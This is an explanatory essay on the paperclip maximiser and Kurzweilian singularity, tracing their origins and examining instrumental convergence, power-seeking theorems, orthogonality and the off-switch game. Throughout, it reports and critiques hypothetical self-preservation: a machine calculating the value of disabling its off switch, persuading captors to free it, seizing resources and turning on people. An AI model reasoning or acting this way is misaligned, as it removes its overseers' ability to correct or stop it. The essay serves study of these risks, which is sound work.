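# The paperclip maximiser and the Kurzweilian singularity as scenarios of smarter-than-human AI

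## What are the two scenarios and where did they come from?

The paperclip maximiser and the Kurzweilian singularity are scenarios of what would happen if people built machines more intelligent than themselves. The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment from 2003, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the artificial intelligence (AI) theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Kurzweilian singularity is a forecast by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, best known from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

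In the paperclip scenario, somebody builds a machine far cleverer than any person, and its only goal turns out to be making paperclips. It seizes metal, energy and computing power so that it can make more of them, and it stops people from interfering because they might switch it off. It converts the Earth into paperclip factories, killing humanity as a side effect, and then starts on space. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum Yudkowsky founded, opens with his best-known line on the subject, that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

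In the merger scenario, people themselves become the more intelligent beings. Computers improve at an accelerating rate until they match human thought, and people connect their brains to them through devices called brain–computer interfaces. The machine part of each person's thinking then grows until it far exceeds the biological part. Eventually a mind might run entirely on a computer through mind uploading, a procedure that copies the brain's functional organisation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces Kurzweil's interest in these ideas to his father's death and quotes him as telling *Rolling Stone* that "A person is a mind file" and that "we have no backup". If he is right about what a person is, death is a loss of data and therefore a problem engineers can work on.

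### The basic terms

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2003 paper by Bostrom that made the paperclip example famous, defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the cleverest people at almost everything, including scientific discovery, wisdom and social skill. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either, because they are not unified enough to count as intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Under this definition, a superintelligence could be a computer, cultured brain tissue or a sufficiently enhanced person.

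*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it. The definition does cover a future in which people survive but can never again achieve much.

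A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* adds that, for a completely rational agent, one can in principle write down the final goals and the trade-offs between them as a utility function. This is a rule U that gives each possible outcome a number. The agent then compares its available actions by their expected utility, which for an action a is

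EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a. The agent picks the action with the highest total.

For a paperclip maximiser, U(o) is the number of paperclips in outcome o. Suppose one plan yields 1,000 paperclips for certain, and another has a one-in-ten chance of yielding a million and otherwise yields none. The expected totals are 1,000 and 100,000 paperclips, so the machine chooses the second plan. If that plan also killed everyone in a city, its expected total would stay the same, unless those people would have made paperclips. People rarely make decisions this way. Bostrom noted that they have competing drives and ideals, and may have no top goal.

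### From a mathematical problem to paperclips

The worry that a machine might carry out a harmless-sounding instruction with terrible results is older than the paperclip scenario. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, lists Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which machines ordered to guard people from harm interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise those who resist. The goal in Williamson's story is about people, but the paperclip scenario needs a goal that doesn't involve them, and the first recorded goal of that kind was mathematical.

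According to Wikipedia, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis (an unproved conjecture about prime numbers) might take over all of Earth's resources to build the supercomputers it needed. The Alignment Forum's *riemann hypothesis catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. Minsky may well deserve the credit, but the evidence is second-hand.

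The story is better documented in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which named it the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe and enlarged it so that the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing material. Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen. The machine might have a decent final goal but fail to foresee that dismantling the solar system would defeat it. He thought this unlikely, because a machine clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice, and researchers would already have seen many smaller mistakes of the same kind in the laboratory. Alternatively, the programmers might make the proof itself the machine's final goal, though to them it was only a means to something else. They want somebody alive to read the proof and would not kill six billion people to get it, but the machine's goal includes neither condition. Yudkowsky thought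 that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" could lead anyone to build such a machine.

Bostrom told nearly the same story in his 2002 paper. Programmers mistakenly make an instrumental goal the machine's final goal and ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns the solar system into one enormous calculator, killing whoever posed the problem. Bostrom referred readers to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's document for more detail. He roughly and tentatively ranked sudden extinctions by probability and placed this scenario fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

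The paperclip example first appeared in writing on 11 March 2003, when Yudkowsky mentioned a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. He did not explain the example or present it as new. That summer Bostrom gave his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, held from 28 July to 2 August, and a copy appeared on his website within days. He uses paperclips twice in the paper, first to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have as its sole goal "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later uses the example to describe a disaster in which the machine transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space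 into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

Paperclips suited the argument better than the earlier object. According to LessWrong, nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, and paperclips carry little emotional charge compared with, say, curing cancer or winning wars. Readers are therefore not tempted to defend the machine's goal.

### Why nobody can settle who thought of it

Yudkowsky's message came almost five months before Bostrom's talk, but that doesn't prove he had the idea first, because Bostrom may have drafted his paper before March. The paper cites two works by Yudkowsky on other matters and credits nobody for the paperclip example. The two men knew each other's work and may have talked.

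Yudkowsky has said that as far as he knows the idea was his, and that he first described it in an even earlier message to a mailing list. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but no such message has publicly turned up. The example caught on quickly among his correspondents. By 15 February 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) could answer someone's doubts about a paperclip-making mind on another list with "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" and expect to be understood.

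The wiki's account of the idea's origin has also changed. The older LessWrong entry says that Bostrom described it first. An edit to LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* instead traced the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, and a further edit, visible in the Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer*, credited the first mention to Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. The surviving documents show only that Yudkowsky wrote the earliest known sentence about a machine devoted to paperclips, and that the earliest known account of what it would do to the world is Bostrom's.

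### Two readings of the same example

The dispute over credit matters mainly because the two men meant different things. They are now associated with different explanations of how the machine gets its goal.

In Bostrom's account, a well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake" in designing the machine's goal system, and the machine faithfully pursues the goal they gave it. Researchers now call this kind of mistake in specifying a goal an outer alignment failure. Retellings usually make the mistake cruder. Arun's *Let's make paperclips!* presents the example as one about "poorly specified artificial intelligence" and asks readers to imagine giving a machine the single objective of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom never wrote that his programmers wanted paperclips, but his later work still places the error with programmers. As IEET (the Institute for Ethics and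 Emerging Technologies) summarises that work, one class of disaster is "perverse instantiation", in which a machine achieves a benign-seeming goal in a way that its makers would hate.

Yudkowsky says he meant a different failure, in which the designers may ask for something sensible but training leaves the machine with another goal, one that looks random to humans. This is called an inner alignment failure. The most efficient way to satisfy that goal, per gram of material, might be to make vast numbers of tiny molecular structures that look a little like paperclips. To avoid suggesting that anyone asked for paperclips, the LessWrong wiki renamed its entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, which now refers to "molecular squiggles".

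A programmer can try to prevent an outer failure by writing a better goal, but this does not help against an inner failure, because the machine never acquires the goal the programmer wrote.

The early documents only weakly support Yudkowsky's account of his own intentions. He gave it in 2018, fifteen years after the remark, which does not specify where the machine's goal came from. In his Riemann catastrophe of 2001, the fault lies with either a short-sighted machine or reckless programmers. In the 2004 message, he writes that people who want something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which sounds like a warning to choose the goal properly. But in a later essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls that his picture of AI in 2002 still started from the human mind. He broke away from that view by trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical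 process that forced particular outcomes without any intelligence behind it. So he could easily have had alien goals in mind by March 2003, though he did not write that in the surviving messages.

Both readings end with a very capable machine whose goal leaves people out, so the arguments about what such a machine would do apply to both.

### What people mean by "singularity"

The history of the other scenario is harder to follow because the word "singularity" has been used for several ideas. In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point at which the usual equations break down. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human affairs in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after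 which human life could not continue in its familiar form. His account does not mention intelligent machines.

The idea of self-improving machines came from another line of thought. Von Neumann had argued in lectures of 1949 that automata above a certain level of complexity could build automata more complex than themselves, and that this process could become "explosive". The British statistician I. J. Good applied the idea to intelligence, writing in 1959 that once a machine is good enough to design an even better one, an "explosion" will clearly occur; lukeprog quotes both passages. Good's better-known paper of 1965 defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and people would never need to invent anything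 again, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for this feedback loop, in which machines design better machines at an increasing rate.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to smarter-than-human machines. In a 1983 magazine piece he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, and complained that it made realistic stories about the far future impossible to write. In a 1993 essay he predicted the technology for superhuman intelligence within thirty years and continued: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Kurzweil kept Vinge's term in his 2005 book, but he expected people to go through the singularity as participants. He based his case on long-run curves of technological progress.

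The word "singularity" had come to mean so many things that Yudkowsky (2007) sorted its users into three schools. Each school has a core claim, and some of its members also make a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
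| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind as smart, so nobody can predict what follows | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, so intelligence surges to superhuman levels | Good, Yudkowsky |

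The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Vinge held that nobody can see past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, which contradicts any attempt to forecast the world of 2099 by extending today's curve of computing progress past that point. The strong form of the intelligence explosion also contradicts such a forecast, because progress should outpace the old curve once the researchers are machines thinking at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky complained that people kept mashing the schools together into "Singularity paste".

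He was right about the distinction but wrong to credit Vinge with coining the word, which Ulam had used in print a quarter of a century earlier. The distinction didn't last long in his own circle. Yudkowsky and colleagues (2010) wrote that later authors had renamed Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity", and cited Vinge and Kurzweil together as examples. People still mix the senses. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity", but also described the transition as part of a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. This is coherent as a statement about accelerating change, but it doesn't describe the sharp break that Vinge had in mind.

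Kurzweil's singularity comes from accelerating technological change and ends with humans merging with machines. The usual paperclip scenario relies on an intelligence explosion, since the machine has to become too powerful for anyone to stop. Neither link is strict. LessWrong points out that a society which had already handed most of its work to machines could lose control to a fairly modest AI without an explosion. And an explosion does not have to happen in a machine. Yudkowsky's example was people with brain–computer interfaces, who would probably use their extra intelligence to design better ones.

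### Both scenarios in one paper

Some of the people in this history took an interest in both outcomes. Good wrote in 1959 that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". Minsky, who imagined a machine wrecking the Earth to prove a theorem, argued in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth and that people should think of them as their children. The clearest case is Bostrom's 2003 paper, which cites a book by Kurzweil as one of three works supporting the claim that superintelligence might arrive within a few decades.

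Just before the paragraph on paperclip factories, the paper also describes benefits that could have come from one of Kurzweil's books. A superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate disease, poverty and unnecessary suffering. It could give people an indefinite lifespan, either by halting and reversing ageing or by offering them uploading, which Bostrom describes as scanning a particular brain and running the same structures on a computer so that memory and personality survive. It could also help people vastly increase their intellectual and emotional capacities. They could then spend their lives on play, relationships, personal growth and "living closer to our ideals".

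In Kurzweil's scenario, people get these things by becoming the superintelligence. In Bostrom's, a separate machine provides them, but only if its makers have given it philanthropy as its final goal. If they get the goal wrong, the machine uses the power that would have cured every disease to make paperclips. Bostrom also described a subtler failure, which he called a false utopia, in which the machine creates a world that people today might judge desirable but that turns out to have permanently lost some things essential to human flourishing. He did not say which things he had in mind.

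## Why would a machine with a trivial goal take over the world's resources?

A paperclip maximiser would take over the world only if that got it more paperclips. The argument that it would do so relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

### The means that most goals share

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example was a chess-playing robot. In a talk given in March 2008 and later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he claimed that without very careful design such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources,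 much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He doubted that locking the robot out of its own code would stop it from improving itself. If a change to the code would win more games, the robot would look for a way around the lock, perhaps by building a second machine to run the improved version.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro with pioneering the idea and gave it the form most people now cite. He wrote that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He named five such goals, which match Omohundro's drives fairly closely, and kept the same five in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

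| Omohundro's drives | Bostrom's convergent means |
|---|---|
| Model and improve oneself | Cognitive enhancement |
| Clarify one's goals as a utility function and act as a rational economic agent | (none) |
| Protect the utility function from changes, and the measurement of utility from corruption | Goal-content integrity |
| Protect oneself | Self-preservation |
| Acquire resources | Resource acquisition |
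| Use resources efficiently | Technological perfection |

Omohundro and Bostrom disagreed about whether a machine would make its own preferences and beliefs consistent. Omohundro argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, and others can take money from him along the way. He concluded that a machine that can inspect itself would remove such flaws. Bostrom thought this too strong, because an agent with some incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker who could exploit them. He also disliked the word "drive", because people can have good reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

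Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the instrumental convergence thesis, as Bostrom words it, needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. For example, a machine can never finish making "as many paperclips as possible", so survival can't raise its chance of finishing. For a maximiser, the thesis makes better sense in terms of expected utility, where a means is worth having if it raises the expected number of paperclips.

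### From paperclips to the planet

The argument requires a goal that has no upper limit and concerns the physical world. If the machine's utility depends on a count of clips stored in its memory, it can simply increase the count. Omohundro made the same point about a chess robot that keeps a register of its wins. A goal can also be too narrow to reach the world. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches, so more computing power would never lead it to consider stopping someone from unplugging it. This is a good objection to Omohundro's example if the robot runs an ordinary chess engine. It doesn't apply to a machine that has to run a factory, because its search already covers suppliers, electricity and people.

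The machine must also be able to plan well over long periods. It has to understand that it is a program running on hardware, that more hardware would help it reach its goal, and that people can switch it off. A system could be brilliant at metallurgy without understanding any of this. If its goal covered only the clips it could make in the next ten minutes, it would have little reason to build a rocket.

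Such a planner has a reason to survive. Omohundro later cut this part of the case down to a single sentence about chess in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), and added that his nine-year-old nephew could follow it, though grown men had stood up in his lectures, red in the face, to shout it down. The arithmetic is easy. As an illustration, suppose a machine can make one million clips a year for ten years, and that each year there is a 10% chance that people switch it off for good before it produces anything. It expects 0.9 million clips in the first year, 0.81 million in the second, and so on:

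0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 5.86 million clips.

If nobody can switch the machine off, it can expect to make 10 million clips. Successfully disabling the switch would therefore gain it about 4.14 million clips, even though nobody gave it any wish to live. But if people would respond to a failed attempt by shutting it down at once, before it had made a single clip, it should try only if its chance of success is above 58.6%.

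The goal requires something to go on making paperclips, but that need not be the original machine. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself or switch bodies, so keeping the goal intact may matter more to such an agent than keeping any particular hardware. The machine would resist anyone who tried to rewrite its goal, provided that it still held the goal after reflecting on it.

The machine would also have a reason to improve itself, since greater intelligence would help it make better plans from then on. But Bostrom noted that intelligence takes time and hardware, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much of its own. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there and digests part of its brain. He expected the incentive for self-improvement to be very strong in the special case where an agent has fairly unbounded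 goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

Resources are useful for nearly any goal. A paperclip maximiser could turn extra metal into more clips, but Bostrom argued that even an agent whose goal concerned only one small region of space would have reason to acquire resources from elsewhere. It could use them to build computers that plan how best to run the region, to make backups, and to defend it. Once it could build a spacecraft that copies itself, one successful launch would be enough to settle much of the observable universe. A paperclip maximiser might still expand this way if its goal gave less weight to clips made later. The clips from a distant galaxy would then count for almost nothing today, but so would the materials, which it would own by then, for a probe launched in a hundred million years, because the discount shrinks both by the same factor. Bostrom therefore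 imagined a sphere of machinery growing at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of the universe carried everything else out of reach.

To take over the world's resources against human opposition, the machine would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough for one agent to dominate all others. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have one. It could develop weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely, and even if its makers confined it to a computer with only a text link to the world, it might persuade them to let it out. A weak paperclip maximiser would have the same reason to take over the Earth as a powerful one, so the goal alone doesn't show that a machine could succeed. Whether any machine could get so far ahead depends mainly on how fast it can improve itself and on what its rivals and human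 opponents do in the meantime.

With that advantage, the machine would use the whole Earth, including its people, as material for its goal. The last assumption is that nothing in the utility function counts against killing them. This is true by definition in the paperclip scenario, but most of the philosophical argument has been about this assumption.

### Would a modest goal be safer?

Limiting the goal to a fixed number of paperclips doesn't remove the incentive to acquire resources. Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if at least a million clips exist and 0 otherwise. It makes a million, counts them and is 99.9% sure of its count, so its expected utility is 0.999. If recounting and replacing any missing clips would raise its confidence to 99.99%, its expected utility would rise by 0.0009. Another recount might add 0.00009. The gains shrink quickly but don't reach zero, so a machine with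 no other goal keeps counting and acquiring equipment to count with. Bostrom described this behaviour in a machine whose goal was just 32 paperclips.

This changes if the utility function penalises effort. If each recount subtracts 0.0001 from the machine's utility, it does one and stops. But the designers have to choose the right penalty. A penalty for using electricity does not discourage a plan that uses little electricity and hurts a lot of people, and the machine might avoid the penalty by building a second machine to do the counting.

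Deadlines can work in a similar way. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or redesign its own mind, because doing so would delay the milk. A demand for speed is less reassuring when the task is hard. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it gives every living person tumours to test its drugs.

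Another proposal is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. If a 95% chance of a million clips is good enough, a satisficer that is 99.9% sure it has made them has no reason to recount. This removes the pressure towards extreme plans but doesn't rule them out. Seizing the world's steel industry would also produce a million clips with at least 95% confidence, so the outcome depends on which acceptable plan the machine finds first. That would probably be an ordinary one, like running a clip factory, but the goal doesn't guarantee it. A satisficer would also have no reason not to turn itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser would meet the target too.

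### What the power-seeking theorem proves

All this depends on examples, and a critic could reply that Omohundro and Bostrom picked goals to suit their conclusion. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues looked for a result that would cover goals in general. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states, the agent's actions move the world from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They asked which actions would be optimal for most reward functions.

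A small decision tree, made up for illustration, shows how the proof works.

```
Start --- stop -------> Off
      \-- carry on ---> Choice ---> Clips
                              \---> Pins
```

Once the machine reaches Off, Clips or Pins, it stays there forever, and only that state's reward matters. We can assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these three final states in six possible orders.

| Off | Clips | Pins | Best first move |
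|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Stop |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Stop |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Carry on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Carry on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Carry on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Carry on |

Carrying on is best in four of the six rows because of a symmetry. If stopping is best in a row, swapping the rewards of Off and Clips makes carrying on best. Every reward function that favours stopping therefore has a partner that favours carrying on, and some that favour carrying on are left over. The swap works because the lower branch contains a relabelled copy of the upper one, plus one more option. If carrying on led to a thousand final states, stopping would be best in only one ordering in 1,001.

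Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If one branch contains a relabelled copy of another, and the environment meets some further conditions, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger branch as the smaller one. They use "most" in this sense. They illustrate the result with *Pac-Man*. A player caught by the ghosts gets stuck on the "game over" screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. If other rewards replace the usual score, survival still tends to be optimal for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run.

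The paper also defines power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is a state, R(s) is its reward, and V\*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2 and the choice between Clips and Pins has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

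An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Power is an average over reward functions, so a few very large gains can raise it, but each reward function counts only once towards the probability that an action is optimal.

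The theorem therefore supports the survival step fairly well but barely supports the later ones. It covers optimal agents that can see everything in a finite world, and the symmetry it relies on is hard to find when that world's randomness is irregular. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and wrote that they did not yet understand formally when seeking power tends to disempower others. They also acknowledged that the rearrangements are not equally likely in practice, because designers try to specify good rewards.

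### Random goals and likely goals

Gallow uses decision theory and reaches a much less alarming answer. He separates two claims that Bostrom conflated: that resources would be useful to a superintelligence, and that it would be rational for the machine to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A machine would also have to consider the drawbacks of pursuing resources. Some people answer that these would be small for a superintelligence, but Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes knowledge of its desires.

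He then supposes that the machine's desires are chosen at random. No possible world is more likely than another to satisfy it, and you can't infer how much it likes one world from how much it likes another. In a one-off decision between any two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. He does find some biases, however, including one towards keeping its present desires and another towards choices that leave more choices for later. The second fits the small tree above, where the three final states are equally likely to be the machine's favourite but two of them require it to carry on.

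Another bias favours acts with more certain outcomes. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average over many random likes and dislikes, so it usually falls near the middle, while an act with one sure outcome can be wonderful or terrible and so comes top more often. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, the probabilities for the three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias also works against the one towards later choices, because a machine that makes itself cleverer can do more but finds it harder to predict what it will do. In an online discussion of a critic's case, Gallow admitted that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out". He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence.

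The weak point in Gallow's argument is his assumption that the machine's attitudes to different worlds are unrelated. If someone likes a world with a million paperclips, you can make a good guess about how they would feel about a million and one. Most goals that people would recognise as goals are structured like this, and many can be achieved to a greater degree with more resources. Random draws from such goals would favour seeking resources much more than Gallow's draws do. But a realistic draw would also include goals with rules attached, such as making clips without breaking the law. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and accepts as fair the objection that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. Counting possible goals, by his method or Turner's, can't show which goals training will produce.

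David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. In his 2026 paper, he writes that they would have to establish that power is useful for many goals, that many agents would actually pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He uses himself as an example of the large gaps between these claims. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even among people who want money, very few want to rule the world.

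The paperclip maximiser has no such scruples, so the bank robbery doesn't count against the scenario as Bostrom and Yudkowsky told it, but it does bear on whether anyone will build such a machine. Nearly any machine will have slightly wrong goals. One that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. Thorstad says the argument needs far worse errors, such as a machine that gives human disempowerment much too little weight, or one that values another goal so highly that achieving enough of it outweighs the harm of disempowering people.

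The second kind of error is easier to make than it sounds. Suppose a machine assigns each person's life the same value as a billion paperclips. Eight billion people are then worth 8 × 10¹⁸ clips. The Earth contains enough iron for roughly 2 × 10²⁷ clips of one gram each, about 250 million times as many. The machine would dismantle the planet even though it assigns value to human lives, because the value of clips adds up without limit.

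Thorstad could accept the arithmetic and ask why anyone should expect a machine to have that utility function. The failures researchers have documented are much milder, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. He also argues that systems trained on most of human knowledge understand moral objections too well to make such crude errors, although a system could understand an objection without caring about it. We can't infer what the machine will care about from I. J. Good's intelligence explosion or Omohundro's drives. Instrumental convergence makes a badly chosen goal much more dangerous, but it doesn't show how likely a machine is to have one.

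### When would it trade?

A machine that needs steel can trade for it or steal it. Suppose, again as an illustration, that people own enough steel for 100 clips and will exchange it for work that reduces the machine's output by 20 clips. Trading gains the machine 80 clips. Stealing the steel uses up equipment worth 5 clips, and if the theft fails, the machine also loses its existing stock of 500. Theft is better only if its chance of success is above 97.5%, so an ordinary machine among watchful people should trade. But a machine with a decisive strategic advantage is practically certain to succeed, and would gain 95 clips by stealing, compared with 80 by trading.

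Economists commonly argue that a highly productive party still gains by trading with a less productive one, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. They assume that neither can turn the other into something more useful. People need land, energy and air. If the machine could make more clips from those than people could ever supply in exchange, it would end up with fewer clips by keeping people alive.

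Bostrom conceded that his conclusions might need important qualifications if a superintelligence could not rule out the existence of others as powerful as itself. It might suspect that it was living in a simulation, with another superintelligence watching how it behaved. Agents that need one another also have reason to be trustworthy, and Bostrom suggested that one might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal and let others verify the change. The IEET commentary on his work calls this odd, since an agent could keep its old goals and hide them from its partners. Either way, good behaviour that depends on a balance of power lasts only while that balance holds. Bostrom warned that a machine which cooperated because it benefited from doing so would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better by destroying them.

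### A machine that is unsure what it should want

Russell illustrates the survival argument with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead. In work with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, he also proposed a solution. Designers would make the machine pursue whatever the person wants, but leave it uncertain about what that is, rather than give it a fixed goal.

Suppose the machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the plan and leaves the person free to switch it off, and the person stops only the harmful version, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The off switch is useful to the machine because the person's decision to press it provides information about the goal.

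The benefit of asking disappears as the machine becomes more certain. If it is certain that the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing by asking. If it also believes that people wrongly stop one good plan in twenty, it expects 9.5 by asking and 10 by disabling the switch. To have a reason to leave the switch working, the machine therefore has to remain uncertain about what its plans are worth and keep believing that people know better than it does.

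This removes the first step of the argument, since the machine no longer has a fixed goal of making paperclips. But it works only if training actually gives the machine the goal of doing what the person wants. In Yudkowsky's reading of the scenario, training gives it some other goal that nobody chose. Such a machine might be very unsure what people want and still have no reason to ask them.

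## Could a highly intelligent machine keep a pointless goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is his reply to the common objection that a mind clever enough to take over the world would realise that paperclips aren't worth it. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If you drew a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a possible mind.

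Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012, writing that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

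In a footnote, he added that the thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Even if the thesis is true, it shows only that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist. To serve as a warning, the scenario needs the stronger claim that people are fairly likely to build a machine with a goal about as bad. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend the weak claim and then rely on the strong one, a "switcheroo" that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. This criticism is fair, though the weak claim still matters against the view that intelligence guarantees good behaviour.

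In *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, Stuart Armstrong argued first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, then that people able to build human-level AI could build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and finally that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that nobody could run in practice. AIXI is given its goal and cannot revise it, so it is weak evidence about minds that can reconsider what they want. Even Armstrong's last step concerns only which goals builders could give a machine, not which goals they would choose or produce by accident.

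### Gandhi and the pill

The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If you learn that a new factory will poison a village, you will oppose it only if you care about the villagers or about something else the poison affects. On Hume's view, a paperclip maximiser could know everything about human suffering and take it into account only when it affected paperclip production.

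Bostrom thought the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. A strong enough standing desire could override those beliefs, or a very intelligent mind might never acquire them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his book, points out that he answers critics by appealing to final goals that "could be" stable and overwhelming. This shows only that such a mind is possible, not that anyone will build one.

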